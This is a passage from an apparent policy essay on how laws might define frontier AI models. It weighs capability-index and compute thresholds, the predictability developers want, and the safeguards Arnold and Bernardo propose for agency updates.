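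### Definitions that adjust themselves

A law can also define frontier models relative to the leading ones, so that the boundary moves without a new rule. Epoch AI publishes a capability index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A law covering every model within 14 points of the leader would then have applied to models scoring at least 152, which were roughly a year behind or less.

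Such a rule would never cover hundreds of obsolete models, but developers would lose the certainty of a fixed number. The rule would also give a private research group a lot of influence over who has legal duties. Google DeepMind funded the study that developed the method, so lawmakers would need some protection against a regulated company shaping the index. A federal agency could adopt only one version of the index, while Epoch AI keeps adding new results.

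A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would be simpler. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But applying the rule would require knowing the size of that run, which developers often keep secret, and the rule would miss efficient models even more often than a fixed threshold does.

### Predictability and the cost of waiting

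The best argument for leaving the number in a statute is that companies can plan around it. A developer may commit billions of dollars to a data centre long before it trains a model there, and it would reasonably object if an official could change its legal duties in the meantime. Arnold and Bernardo list two other common worries about flexible definitions: that an agency will extend a law far beyond what legislators intended, and that it won't have the expertise to choose a good threshold.

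They propose several safeguards:

- a clause stating the purpose of the law and the outer limits of any update
- reviews at regular intervals, with a fixed procedure
- a list of the evidence and public input that the agency must consider
- a competent agency with access to experts, and enough staff to make urgent changes between reviews
- adequate notice and an opportunity to comment

One of their sample purpose clauses would limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. An agency could add model B because of its hacking ability, but could not start regulating mundane chatbots. This is a better limit than the FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering thresholds, because it restricts the kind of model an official can add rather than which way the threshold can move.

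Congress could also limit the size of each change, for instance by letting the agency lower the threshold by no more than a factor of ten without new legislation. That would cover about two years of efficiency gains at a threefold yearly rate, but only one year at the tenfold rate. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions for models that are above the line but no longer worrying. A developer might apply for one after a model has been in use for months without adding to the risk, and the agency could grant it without changing the threshold for everyone else.

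Developers could keep much of the predictability they want if each change applied only to training runs that began at least six months after its announcement. Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that the largest runs typically last 100 days, so few developers would be caught mid-run. Over those six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.7 at the threefold rate and 3.2 at the tenfold rate. An agency could allow for that decline when it chose the new number, but it can't realistically do so for a rule that takes three and a half years.
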